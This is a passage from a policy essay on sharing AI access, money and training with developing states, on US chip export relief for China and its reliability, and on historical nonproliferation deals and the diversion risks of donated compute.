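Hosted access can bring a country close to the frontier in a day, if its people can pay. When Dennis and colleagues checked in January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Software developers who build on a model pay by the amount of text instead. Moderate use of one leading model cost them about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of capability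 have been falling quickly, but the most capable models still cost more. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, though some customers in rich countries would then disguise their location to get the lower price.

The greater worry is that the owner can end access. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), written by think tanks that advise the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses. A continuity clause could, for example, require a company to give a hospital a year's notice before withdrawing a model. Such a clause would be most useful if a court or an AI agency could enforce it.

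Belfield describes a compromise in which the developer transfers the model to a licensed organisation in the recipient country, which then sells access to local users. An AI agency would oversee both the transfer and the organisation. The country would get more control over prices and service, and the model would keep running if the connection abroad failed. But the organisation would need its own data centre and enough security to prevent theft of the weights, which few developing states could provide today.

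Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties. A country can run one on its own machines and keep it permanently, and its ministries can use it without sending citizens' data abroad. Demand is large, since people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Running a model for a whole population still takes a lot of compute, so the free download removes only some of the cost.

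Mallaby wants Washington and Beijing to agree to ban powerful open-weight models, which would deprive developing states of the AI that leaves them least dependent. Chatham House describes these states as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, and the ban would remove the best of the Chinese ones. An agency would probably have to compensate these states with hosted access on unusually secure terms.

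Locally adapted models may be the most useful for everyday purposes. Most leading models work best in English, so a nurse or farmer may get more from a smaller model that understands the local language. Nigeria has an open multilingual model called N-ATLAS, and the Aya project, run by the company Cohere, collected training data in dozens of neglected languages. Adapting a model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, but it requires good local data, which many countries have not collected or keep in scattered, outdated files. The choice of starting model also matters, because a team can keep an open-weight model it has adapted but can lose its work on a model hosted on a company's servers when the company retires that model.

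### Money

Money lets a government buy whatever it decides the country needs, which may be a power line rather than chips. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may therefore value cash more than goods of the same price. But money does little for self-determination if the country spends it all on subscriptions to foreign AI services.

Grants suit the poorest countries, where the UN report finds that likely returns are often too low to attract private investors. Loans make more sense for projects that earn income, such as a data centre with paying customers. Borrowing to buy chips is risky because the chips may be out of date before the loan is repaid. Lenders often want their own country's companies to benefit. For example, the Export-Import Bank of the United States finances purchases of American AI by low- and middle-income countries, and authorised nearly $8 million for this between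 January 2020 and September 2023.

The most ambitious offer would be a share of AI profits. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise now to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of the world's economic output. The promise costs a company little while such profits are unlikely, so it makes sense to ask for it early. Alternatively, a public fund could buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would grow as the companies did, so its payouts would be largest in the scenarios where poorer countries had lost the most work to AI.

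Shares that a fund already owned would also be more dependable than a company's promise of future payments. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns and meant to pass the excess to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the arrangement to attract investors. Even with a secure fund, somebody would have to decide whether to divide the money by country, by population or by need, and whether to pay governments or individuals.

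The UN's own plans are much smaller. In 2024 its advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Member states then asked Secretary-General António Guterres for voluntary financing options (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations soon (The Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). He leaves office at the end of December.

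A $3 billion fund divided evenly among 130 countries would give each about $23 million. At 2025 prices, that would buy roughly 740 H100 chips and leave nothing for electricity or staff. The fund could help countries get started, especially if neighbours pooled their shares, but it could not make them competitors in AI.

### Training

Short courses are cheap and quick, and they can teach civil servants or programmers to use existing tools, but their graduates often move abroad. In 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there, and the best researchers at leading companies can earn more than $1 million a year. A donor that pays only for courses may therefore end up training staff for laboratories in its own country.

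Research posts give people a reason to stay. They are slower and more expensive, because a researcher needs colleagues and compute as well as a salary. No developing state can match the highest salaries, but many people would accept much less to do interesting work at home. Companies have started projects such as an innovation lab that Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 planned for Nairobi in 2024. Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-backed network to share AI expertise. Over ten or twenty years, research posts may reduce dependence more than shipments of chips would.

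Help in building regulators would be especially useful to an AI agency. According to the UN report, 59% of member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. A government without specialists can't test a model or investigate an incident, so it could join an agency and still be unable to comply. Paying for a small technical office would lower the cost of joining (C in the inequality). The office would help the country even if the agency failed, because officials could use it to judge the AI products that foreign companies were trying to sell them. Advisers might simply copy their own country's rules, which is one reason the South Centre wants developing countries to help write the standards.

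The IAEA carries out inspections, but it also trains people in member states through technical cooperation projects. An AI agency could follow this model by employing people from developing states as inspectors and evaluators. They would learn skills that are hard to get elsewhere, and their governments would have less reason to see the agency as a foreign police force.

### Tying access to safety

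The Oxford *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025) tries to combine the argument from fairness with protection against misuse. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Because non-proliferation is part of the definition, a supplier that withholds a dangerous capability is not breaking a promise to share. The framework also lists what recipient countries need in place to be ready.

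The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) makes practical proposals for India's AI summit in February 2026. India would use its public supercomputers as the first hub of a shared AI infrastructure. Partner countries would get compute credits, multilingual models and training for government teams. The hub would have built-in standards for safety and consent, and the models would come with responsible licences. Patent pools, which have helped make medicines affordable, could do the same for important AI techniques.

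A licence does little to stop someone who has downloaded a model and means to misuse it. The proposal partly avoids this problem by concentrating on small, efficient models, which are less likely to be dangerous, though small models keep getting better. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests a more general rule that developers decide how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the risk of misuse. A model that identifies crop diseases could be free for anyone to download, while a frontier model that could help with cyberattacks would be available only through its owner's servers. Under this rule, developing states would have the most freedom with the least capable models but would remain customers for the most valuable ones, where safety and self-determination conflict most.

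Some sharing can go ahead without settling this. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting at once with internet infrastructure and with narrow applications for health, farming and public services, which raise few security concerns. The G77 has asked for both. A sponsor that delivered them before negotiations began would have less to offer in return for a signature, but developing states would have more reason to believe its next promise.

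Developing states might accept safety conditions more readily if they helped to write them. The Oxford proposals include a review of AI's effects, led by people from these countries, that would cover harms such as disinformation, biometric surveillance and the exploitation of workers who label training data. Acceptance also depends on whether a condition relates to the help being offered. Any careful supplier would ask a state to keep a shared model secure. But if the agency also asks the state to support a ban on powerful open-weight models, the state has to give up AI that nobody can take away in exchange for access that others could withdraw.

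## Whether China wants chip-control relief and would believe the offer

An offer of chips to China can fail if China doesn't want what Washington is offering or doesn't believe the supply will last. Washington relaxed some of its controls in 2025 and 2026 without demanding any commitment on AI, which provides evidence on both points.

### From the H20 to the H200

In October 2022 Washington barred sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia responded with slower versions, the A800 and H800, and a year later Washington barred those as well. Nvidia then designed the H20, which it could sell in China without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed one. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the White House had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue from those sales.

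By then Beijing was discouraging buyers. Rhodium Group points to Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically ruled out new H20 installations, whether or not anyone enforced them. In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the chip, and officials asked companies to explain why they needed it. Chinese leaders had reportedly taken offence when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

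The H200 is a much stronger chip, and Washington had barred it from China until Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved customers could buy it. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Washington collects its 25% share as a tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). They probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

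By 11 May 2026, American officials had licensed the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000. But very few had arrived by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the number was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

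Beijing had become stricter than Washington about sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies. In July it was preparing to let companies buy some H200s if they explained how many they wanted and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The total might stay below 200,000. That was less than a quarter of the number Washington had licensed and less than half of what the companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026).

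ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by August. Regulators wanted them to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The companies could send them to Hong Kong, but the city doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, two people told Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

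That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, equivalent to roughly 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Perhaps nobody has paid for most of the stockpile yet, or buyers got the chips by another route, or the estimate is too high. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China and hasn't explained why.

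Bessent's explanation on 20 November was "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China works on its own chips, and he thought the country was probably many years behind, AsiaOne reports. He is right that China has taken few of the chips it could have had, but his wording wrongly suggests that customers had lost interest.

### What the companies want and what Beijing wants

Prices are the best evidence of what Chinese companies want. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow into China, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. These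 cards are weaker, and the companies can buy them under current export rules.

Companies that couldn't buy the best chips rented them. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies could use computing power abroad equal to about a million H100s, around three-quarters of it in South-East Asia. In March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with 80 terabytes of data on 60 hard disks in their suitcases, bound for servers their employer had rented there. Later they could do the same work remotely.

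Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, has looked hardest for chips. It stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing its K3 model because it was short of compute. It reportedly sought Nvidia chips in European data centres (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Documents obtained by Bloomberg also appear to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned B300 chips, a type of Blackwell, inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

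DeepSeek has relied more on Chinese hardware. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek used about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to refine a 1.6-trillion-parameter model after its initial training, a stage called post-training. This doesn't show that Huawei's chips could have handled the initial training too. DeepSeek was also among the companies Beijing considered for H200 permits.

Building a domestic chip industry matters more to Beijing than buying foreign chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it allowed in some Nvidia H200s to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping its goal of self-sufficiency. Officials told companies to train models on the H200s but to run finished models on Chinese processors where they could. The state needs enough foreign chips to keep its laboratories competitive, but every extra one takes a sale from Huawei.

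Rhodium Group explains that even generous licences would not change this policy, because Chinese buyers have seen one crackdown and expect another, so they need a domestic alternative. Washington has also argued that it should sell better chips as Huawei's improve, to keep Nvidia competitive. If it does, China can win further relief by making better chips, without promising anything about AI safety.

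### Which relief would still be worth something

More H200 licences would be worth very little to the Chinese state, which has refused most of those already on offer. In the invented example at the start, a rival needed an offer worth at least 4, even when it was certain the offer would be honoured. If Beijing values H200s at 2, they will not be enough even if delivery is guaranteed.

Chips for running finished models are a poor offer for the same reason. Beijing has reserved that part of the market for Chinese manufacturers, so it has more reason to turn down these chips than any other form of relief. They looked attractive as a first concession because they would help Chinese industry a lot and frontier training only a little, which makes them the easiest relief for Washington to grant.

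Blackwell chips would be worth more, since China has nothing close to them and companies already pay black-market prices for them. It isn't clear how many Beijing would let in. It might admit just enough for training, as with the H200, in which case the offer would be valuable but small.

Rented compute is more likely to satisfy both the companies and the state. Companies could use the best chips, and Huawei would not have to compete with imports in Chinese data centres. Beijing already seems more relaxed about American chips when they stay outside the mainland. The supply of rented compute has also tightened. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia began limiting how much its overseas partners could rent to Chinese customers. Washington's November rule soon restricted rentals much further. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront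 Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the combined pressure from Washington and American laboratories as a serious threat to Chinese developers.

Washington could therefore offer access that China badly needs. But Chinese companies had most of that access until November, and Beijing may refuse to make concessions to regain it.

Beijing would probably value memory chips and chipmaking equipment most, because they would help China replace Nvidia. It reportedly asked for high-bandwidth memory in 2025. A sponsor also has the most reason to withhold these goods. I would rank equipment first and H200s last by how much Beijing wants them, which is nearly the reverse of Washington's willingness to sell them.

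### Washington's record since 2022

China also has to ask how long any relief would last. These are the main changes in American policy since the controls began.

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred the A100, the H100 and equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Barred the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory |
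| January to May 2025 | Issued the AI diffusion rule, then scrapped it |
| April to July 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, then promised licences |
| May to July 2025 | Restricted chip-design software, then lifted the restriction |
| September to November 2025 | Extended its export blacklist to companies that listed firms own, then suspended the extension for a year |
| December 2025 | Allowed sales of the H200 |
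| November 2026 | Restricted remote access through overseas data centres |

Several of these changes helped China, but they still make planning difficult, because a company that builds a data centre around American chips needs spare parts and newer models for years. Four of the reversals happened in 2025 under one president, so China can't protect itself just by finishing a deal before the next election. The changes also hurt American companies. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when it suddenly couldn't sell the H20.

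The administration has also contradicted itself about what it was trading. In July 2025 Lutnick suggested that the H20 decision was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets. Rhodium Group notes that Bessent had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that there would be no such exchange. In November 2026 Bessent publicly blamed Lutnick's department for being slow to restrict Nvidia chips, according to The New Indian Express' *Bessent blames Lutnick’s Commerce Department for delay in curbing Nvidia chip flow* (2026). Chinese negotiators could reasonably be unsure which of the two could commit the administration to a deal.

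The latest dispute is over an unwritten deal. According to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026), the trade truce depended on Washington holding off on new technology restrictions and China keeping critical minerals flowing. When the November rule came out, China's foreign ministry said it ran "counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". American officials had complained that China was sending magnets too slowly. Without a text, it is impossible to tell who broke the deal first, or whether both sides thought they had agreed to the same thing.

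### Licences, treaties and statutes

A future promise could be stronger than these, depending on its legal form. An export licence is the weakest form. The Commerce Department's regulations let it revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a Chinese buyer or an American chipmaker would have little chance of overturning one in court.

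A treaty would commit the United States under international law, but two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it, and a later president could still withdraw. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Both treaties required six months' notice. A similar clause would give China more warning than a licence does, and so time to find other suppliers or stop its own concessions.

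A statute would be harder to reverse because Congress would have to pass another one. The statute could require the Commerce Department to license agreed quantities of compute for as long as an AI agency found China in compliance. That would be the strongest promise available, though Congress would almost certainly let the president suspend sales in an emergency. But getting Congress to pass such a law would be difficult.

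Congress has been considering how to stop a president from granting relief. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would treat sales of advanced AI chips to China somewhat like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress, which would have 30 days to block them. The president could veto a block, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds vote in both houses to stop a sale. The SAFE Chips Act, a Senate bill from December 2025, would for 30 months require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for any chips better than those China could already buy. The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer chips to American customers first. The Senate put it in its version of the 2025 defence bill, but the final law left it out.

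Other bills would make relief safer without ruling it out. The Chip Security Act would require checks on where chips are. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control cloud rentals of chips as it controls chip exports, so its effect would depend on how an administration used that power.

Members of Congress can also make relief politically harder without passing legislation. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and wrote the OVERWATCH bill, published details of the H200 applications, which are normally confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the 2018 act. The release drew attention to licences for companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, including Alibaba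 and Tencent. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned shortly before in a scandal involving alleged Chinese espionage. Any president who offered chips to Beijing now would have to defend the decision in public.

### Four earlier deals

The United States has often traded technology or sanctions relief for restraint. Four cases resemble a chips-for-safety deal closely enough to be useful.

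| Deal | American offer | Other side's commitment | Delivery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's missile exports, 1992–2000 | Sanctions waivers and permission to launch American satellites | Not to export certain missiles or, later, help others build them | Several waivers, but satellite launches ended | Sales of complete missiles mostly stopped; sales of parts and know-how continued |
| North Korea's Agreed Framework, 1994 | Two power reactors, fuel oil and better relations | To freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium programme | Oil, often late; no finished reactors | The freeze lasted eight years, then the deal collapsed |
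| India's nuclear waiver, 2008 | Civilian nuclear trade | Inspections of civilian sites and no further nuclear tests | Fuel and technology from several countries | The deal survived |
| Iran's nuclear deal, 2015 | Relief from sanctions | Limits on enrichment and close inspection | Oil sales resumed, but many banks and investors stayed away | Iran complied until the United States left |

The missile deal is the most relevant because it was also between the United States and China. In February 1992 China promised in writing to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier countries restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The United States lifted sanctions the next month. The two governments then argued over whether the guidelines covered the M-11, which had an advertised range just under the limit. In 1993 the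 United States imposed sanctions again after concluding that China had sent M-11 parts to Pakistan. In 1994 China agreed to take into account how far a missile could fly with a lighter load, and the United States lifted those sanctions too.

Congress tightened the rules on satellites in 1998, after American companies allegedly helped China improve its rockets. In November 2000 China made a broader promise not to help other countries build nuclear-capable missiles, and Washington said it would resume licensing satellite launches. Within a year, Washington sanctioned a Chinese company over sales to Pakistan, and the launches never resumed. China did publish missile export controls in 2002. The promises worked better for whole missiles, which are easy to recognise, than for components and advice.

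North Korea's commitments were easier to check. Inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon nuclear site and could see that its reactor was off. The United States had promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors by a target date of 2003. But Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks after its signing, and money for the oil was often late. Builders did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002. Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another way to make a bomb. Oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in 2006, tested a nuclear weapon.

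India got a more durable concession. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most trade in nuclear materials, exempted India from its usual rules, and Congress approved a separate US-India agreement. The group works by consensus, so Washington could not cancel the exemption alone. In return, India promised to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection and keep its moratorium on nuclear tests. The deal was easy for India to keep because its weapons programme could continue. American companies sold India no reactors in the years that followed, but it could buy uranium from countries such as Kazakhstan, Russia and Canada.

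The Iran deal had the best inspections but did the least to protect Iran against an American withdrawal. The State Department told Congress in 2015 that the deal was neither a treaty nor a signed document. Forty-seven Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed those limits a year later.

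Even before Trump left the nuclear deal, Iran got less than it expected, because lifting sanctions did not oblige anyone to trade. Many foreign banks feared the American sanctions that remained. Iran agreed to buy about 100 aircraft from Airbus, but only three arrived.

### What a chip deal could copy

A chip licence has the same weakness. Nvidia had permission to ship H200s and stopped anyway. For Beijing to rely on its offer, Washington would have to promise to deliver specific quantities of computing power by specific dates, and arrange contracts with companies willing to provide it. A state-backed buyer could pay in advance into an account that released the money only on delivery.

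India's best protection was having several independent suppliers, which would be hard to copy with chips because almost every advanced chip depends on American technology. A Dutch or South Korean promise would be worth little if Washington withdrew its permission. Allies could still sign the deal and agree to object if Washington abandoned it without a finding from the AI agency. That would make a reversal embarrassing for Washington but would not prevent it.

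The Iranian and North Korean cases support giving China something useful early. A president can't cancel computing time that China has already used, so six months of access to the best chips might be more convincing than a ten-year promise, even though the promise would be worth more if kept. China could complete one safety step for each six-month period and stop if Washington didn't renew access. This would work well for commitments that China can pause or repeat, such as exchanging test results, but poorly for permanent ones, because Beijing would lose its bargaining power once it had fulfilled them.

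China also has a form of protection that Iran lacked, because it could hurt the United States by restricting mineral exports if Washington broke its promise. Chinese restrictions on rare earths have already helped reverse one American chip ban. China suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until 27 November 2026, which let it reconsider after a year. A written deal could pair the two kinds of relief by having minerals licences and compute licences come up for renewal on the same day. The November chip rule shows that the threat of mineral restrictions won't always deter Washington.

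I think the chance that Washington would honour a multi-year promise based only on licences is well below the two-thirds that the hypothetical rival required. A six-month deal with contracts already in place might meet that threshold. A statute would help more than any other legal change, but a president would struggle to get one through the present Congress.

### Whether China would keep its side

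American doubts about China have a similar basis. In a trade deal signed in January 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years, on top of 2017 levels. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought none of the extra amount. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, but probably not all. In 2015 Xi promised that China would not steal commercial secrets through hacking. Such attacks seemed to decline for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

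Evasion of American chip controls is also worrying, but it is better evidence of how badly end-use conditions work without Beijing's help than of whether Beijing would honour an agreement it had signed. A Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). The House committee also found that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as partners in its Chinese sales. China never promised to enforce the American rules, and it regards many of them as illegitimate.

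The H200 episode gives a better idea of what Beijing could do if it wanted to. China's largest technology companies wanted the chips, had American permission to buy them and were losing business for lack of compute. Beijing still kept most of the chips out. Its control was imperfect, since small quantities got in through intermediaries, but a government that can do this could probably also stop the same companies from publishing their most powerful models.

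Beijing would have less reason to restrict open-weight models than to keep out Nvidia, because keeping out Nvidia helps Huawei, while restricting the models would hurt Chinese developers and the many businesses that use their work. Beijing might comply while it feared the models itself and lose interest if that fear faded. Washington would quickly notice if Beijing stopped complying, because model releases are public. A secret training run would be harder to detect, like the missile parts that went to Pakistan, and Washington might learn about it only after China had received the chips.

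## Whether the offers would spread dangerous capability

Relaxing export controls on China and giving chips to Kenya carry different dangers, even if the chips are identical. China has laboratories that can train frontier models, and more computing power would let them train better ones sooner. China is the competitor that worries Washington, so the danger depends on how many months of progress the relief would give it. Kenya has no such laboratory, so the danger is that somebody else would use the chips, such as a Chinese developer renting them through a front company. Export officials call this diversion, the passing of controlled chips or computing power to a buyer who isn't allowed to have them.

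A grant would also involve far fewer chips. By May 2026 Washington had licensed about 880,000 H200s and comparable chips for companies with Chinese ties, whereas a generous grant to a developing state might contain 1,000. Chinese companies could reportedly use computing power abroad equal to a million H100s, so even if all 1,000 chips ended up serving Chinese developers, they would add only about 0.1%. A leak from one small grant would therefore hardly speed up Chinese AI development, though one from a country's whole commercial data-centre industry could.

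A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, whereas a smuggler has to move a thousand chips to get a thousand chips' worth of computing power. Theft from a single badly guarded server in a small country could therefore do as much damage as theft from one in a large country.

### What a sponsor can see and take back

The table lists the offers roughly from safest to riskiest, based on how closely a sponsor can monitor their use and how much it can withdraw.

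| Offer | What the sponsor can watch | What it can withdraw | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Who attends | Future courses | Everything the students learned |
| Hosted access | Each request and answer | Access, at once | Answers already given |
| Cloud credits | The customer and the size of each job | Unused computing time | Any model the customer has trained and copied out |
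| Delivered chips | Their rough location, with the right equipment | Updates, spare parts and later deliveries | The chips, for as long as they work |
| Open-weight models | Almost nothing after the download | Nothing | The model, permanently |

*Training* is an exception, because nobody can withdraw knowledge or monitor graduates for the rest of their careers. It comes first because it adds little dangerous capability. Ordinary courses teach what is already in textbooks and online, and a graduate who wanted to do harm would still need a model and a computer to run it on. A research post inside a frontier laboratory would be riskier. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the uranium-enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs home, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

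*Hosted access* gives the sponsor the most control over a powerful model. The owner can record requests, refuse the dangerous ones and close an account within minutes. But customers keep the answers, and a developer who collects enough of them can train another model on them, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a sponsor gave a developing state many free accounts, somebody would have to check who was using them.

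*Cloud credits* rank lower because customers bring their own software. The cloud company can see that a university has used 200 chips for a week, but it usually can't see what the chips were used for, and many customers would leave if it looked. The university could be running an open-weight model without safeguards. The company can end access as quickly as the owner of a hosted model can, but by then the university may have trained and downloaded a model.

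*Delivered chips* work without the sponsor's cooperation, and their new owner can resell them or use them for something else, but nobody can copy them, and they fall behind newer chips within a few years. Chipmaking equipment, which only a rival could use on a large scale, would be harder to control because it keeps producing new chips.

*Open-weight models* come last because any member that receives one can post it online, so a sponsor can't reserve it for members. A model no better than those already online adds little danger, so a sponsor that wanted to share open-weight models with developing states could wait until equally capable ones were public.

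Money is as risky as whatever the recipient buys with it.

### How far 1,000 chips would go

Suppose a sponsor delivers 1,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40% of an H100's peak speed, which is a reasonable rate for training. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra duties. The granted chips could perform about a third of that many operations in 90 days and would need nearly ten months to cross the threshold. A hundred times as many chips would reach about 30 times the threshold in 90 days.

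As of 2026, even the EU threshold is far below the computation used to train frontier models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 1,000 chips would take about 40 years to perform that many, so a grant of that size would not turn a developing state into a frontier developer. With 100,000 chips, it would take less than five months.

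The grant of 1,000 chips could still train a useful model. Training DeepSeek's R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would take these chips a little under four months, and better methods should now produce a stronger model from the same amount of computation. The chips would also exceed Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations after 29 days.

The grant could still enable misuse of existing models, because running or adapting a model takes far less computation than training one. R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of one) and performs roughly two operations per parameter. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, but even at a tenth of their training speed, the grant's chips would produce about 540,000 tokens a second, enough to run some 10,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. Adapting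 the model with a billion tokens of new text would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the grant's 90-day total.

The danger of donated compute depends mostly on the best model the recipient can run on it, and the best open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier. A criminal gang doesn't need a government's chips to run one, because it can rent a few servers. Donated chips would add scale, which would matter more to a military or intelligence agency than to a gang. A training-compute threshold such as the EU's would not apply to any of these groups, since none of them would be training a large model.

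### What nuclear aid did

Nuclear aid is the nearest precedent for judging whether peaceful help spreads dangerous capability. For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that, allowing for other causes, countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

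India is one of Fuhrmann's case studies. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. The United States also trained about 1,100 Indian scientists between 1955 and 1974. India used plutonium from the Canadian reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that since 1972, states receiving IAEA technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle (from mining uranium to handling spent fuel) had been more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This weakens the case for an AI agency that copies the IAEA by combining inspections with technical help.

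Neither study can fully separate the effect of aid from the motives of the governments that request it. A government already thinking about a bomb has a good reason to request reactors and training. Also, perhaps only 30 countries have ever seriously explored nuclear weapons, so a few cases can change the result.

Other scholars find weaker effects. Matthew Kroenig attributes proliferation to sensitive help, such as enrichment plants or bomb designs, rather than to civilian cooperation in general. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2017) found that from 1954 to 2000, countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than countries without them. Miller argues that a power programme makes a bomb easier to build but also attracts scrutiny and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Alexander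 Montgomery has argued that foreign help can even slow a weapons programme, because badly run programmes make poor use of it.

These findings may be compatible. Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which covered research and training, while Miller looked at power programmes, which tie a country to foreign suppliers for decades. Help that a country can keep using on its own may raise the risk, while help that needs constant renewal may lower it. If so, nuclear history gives some support to the ranking above, since hosted access and cloud credits need constant renewal and chips and open weights don't.

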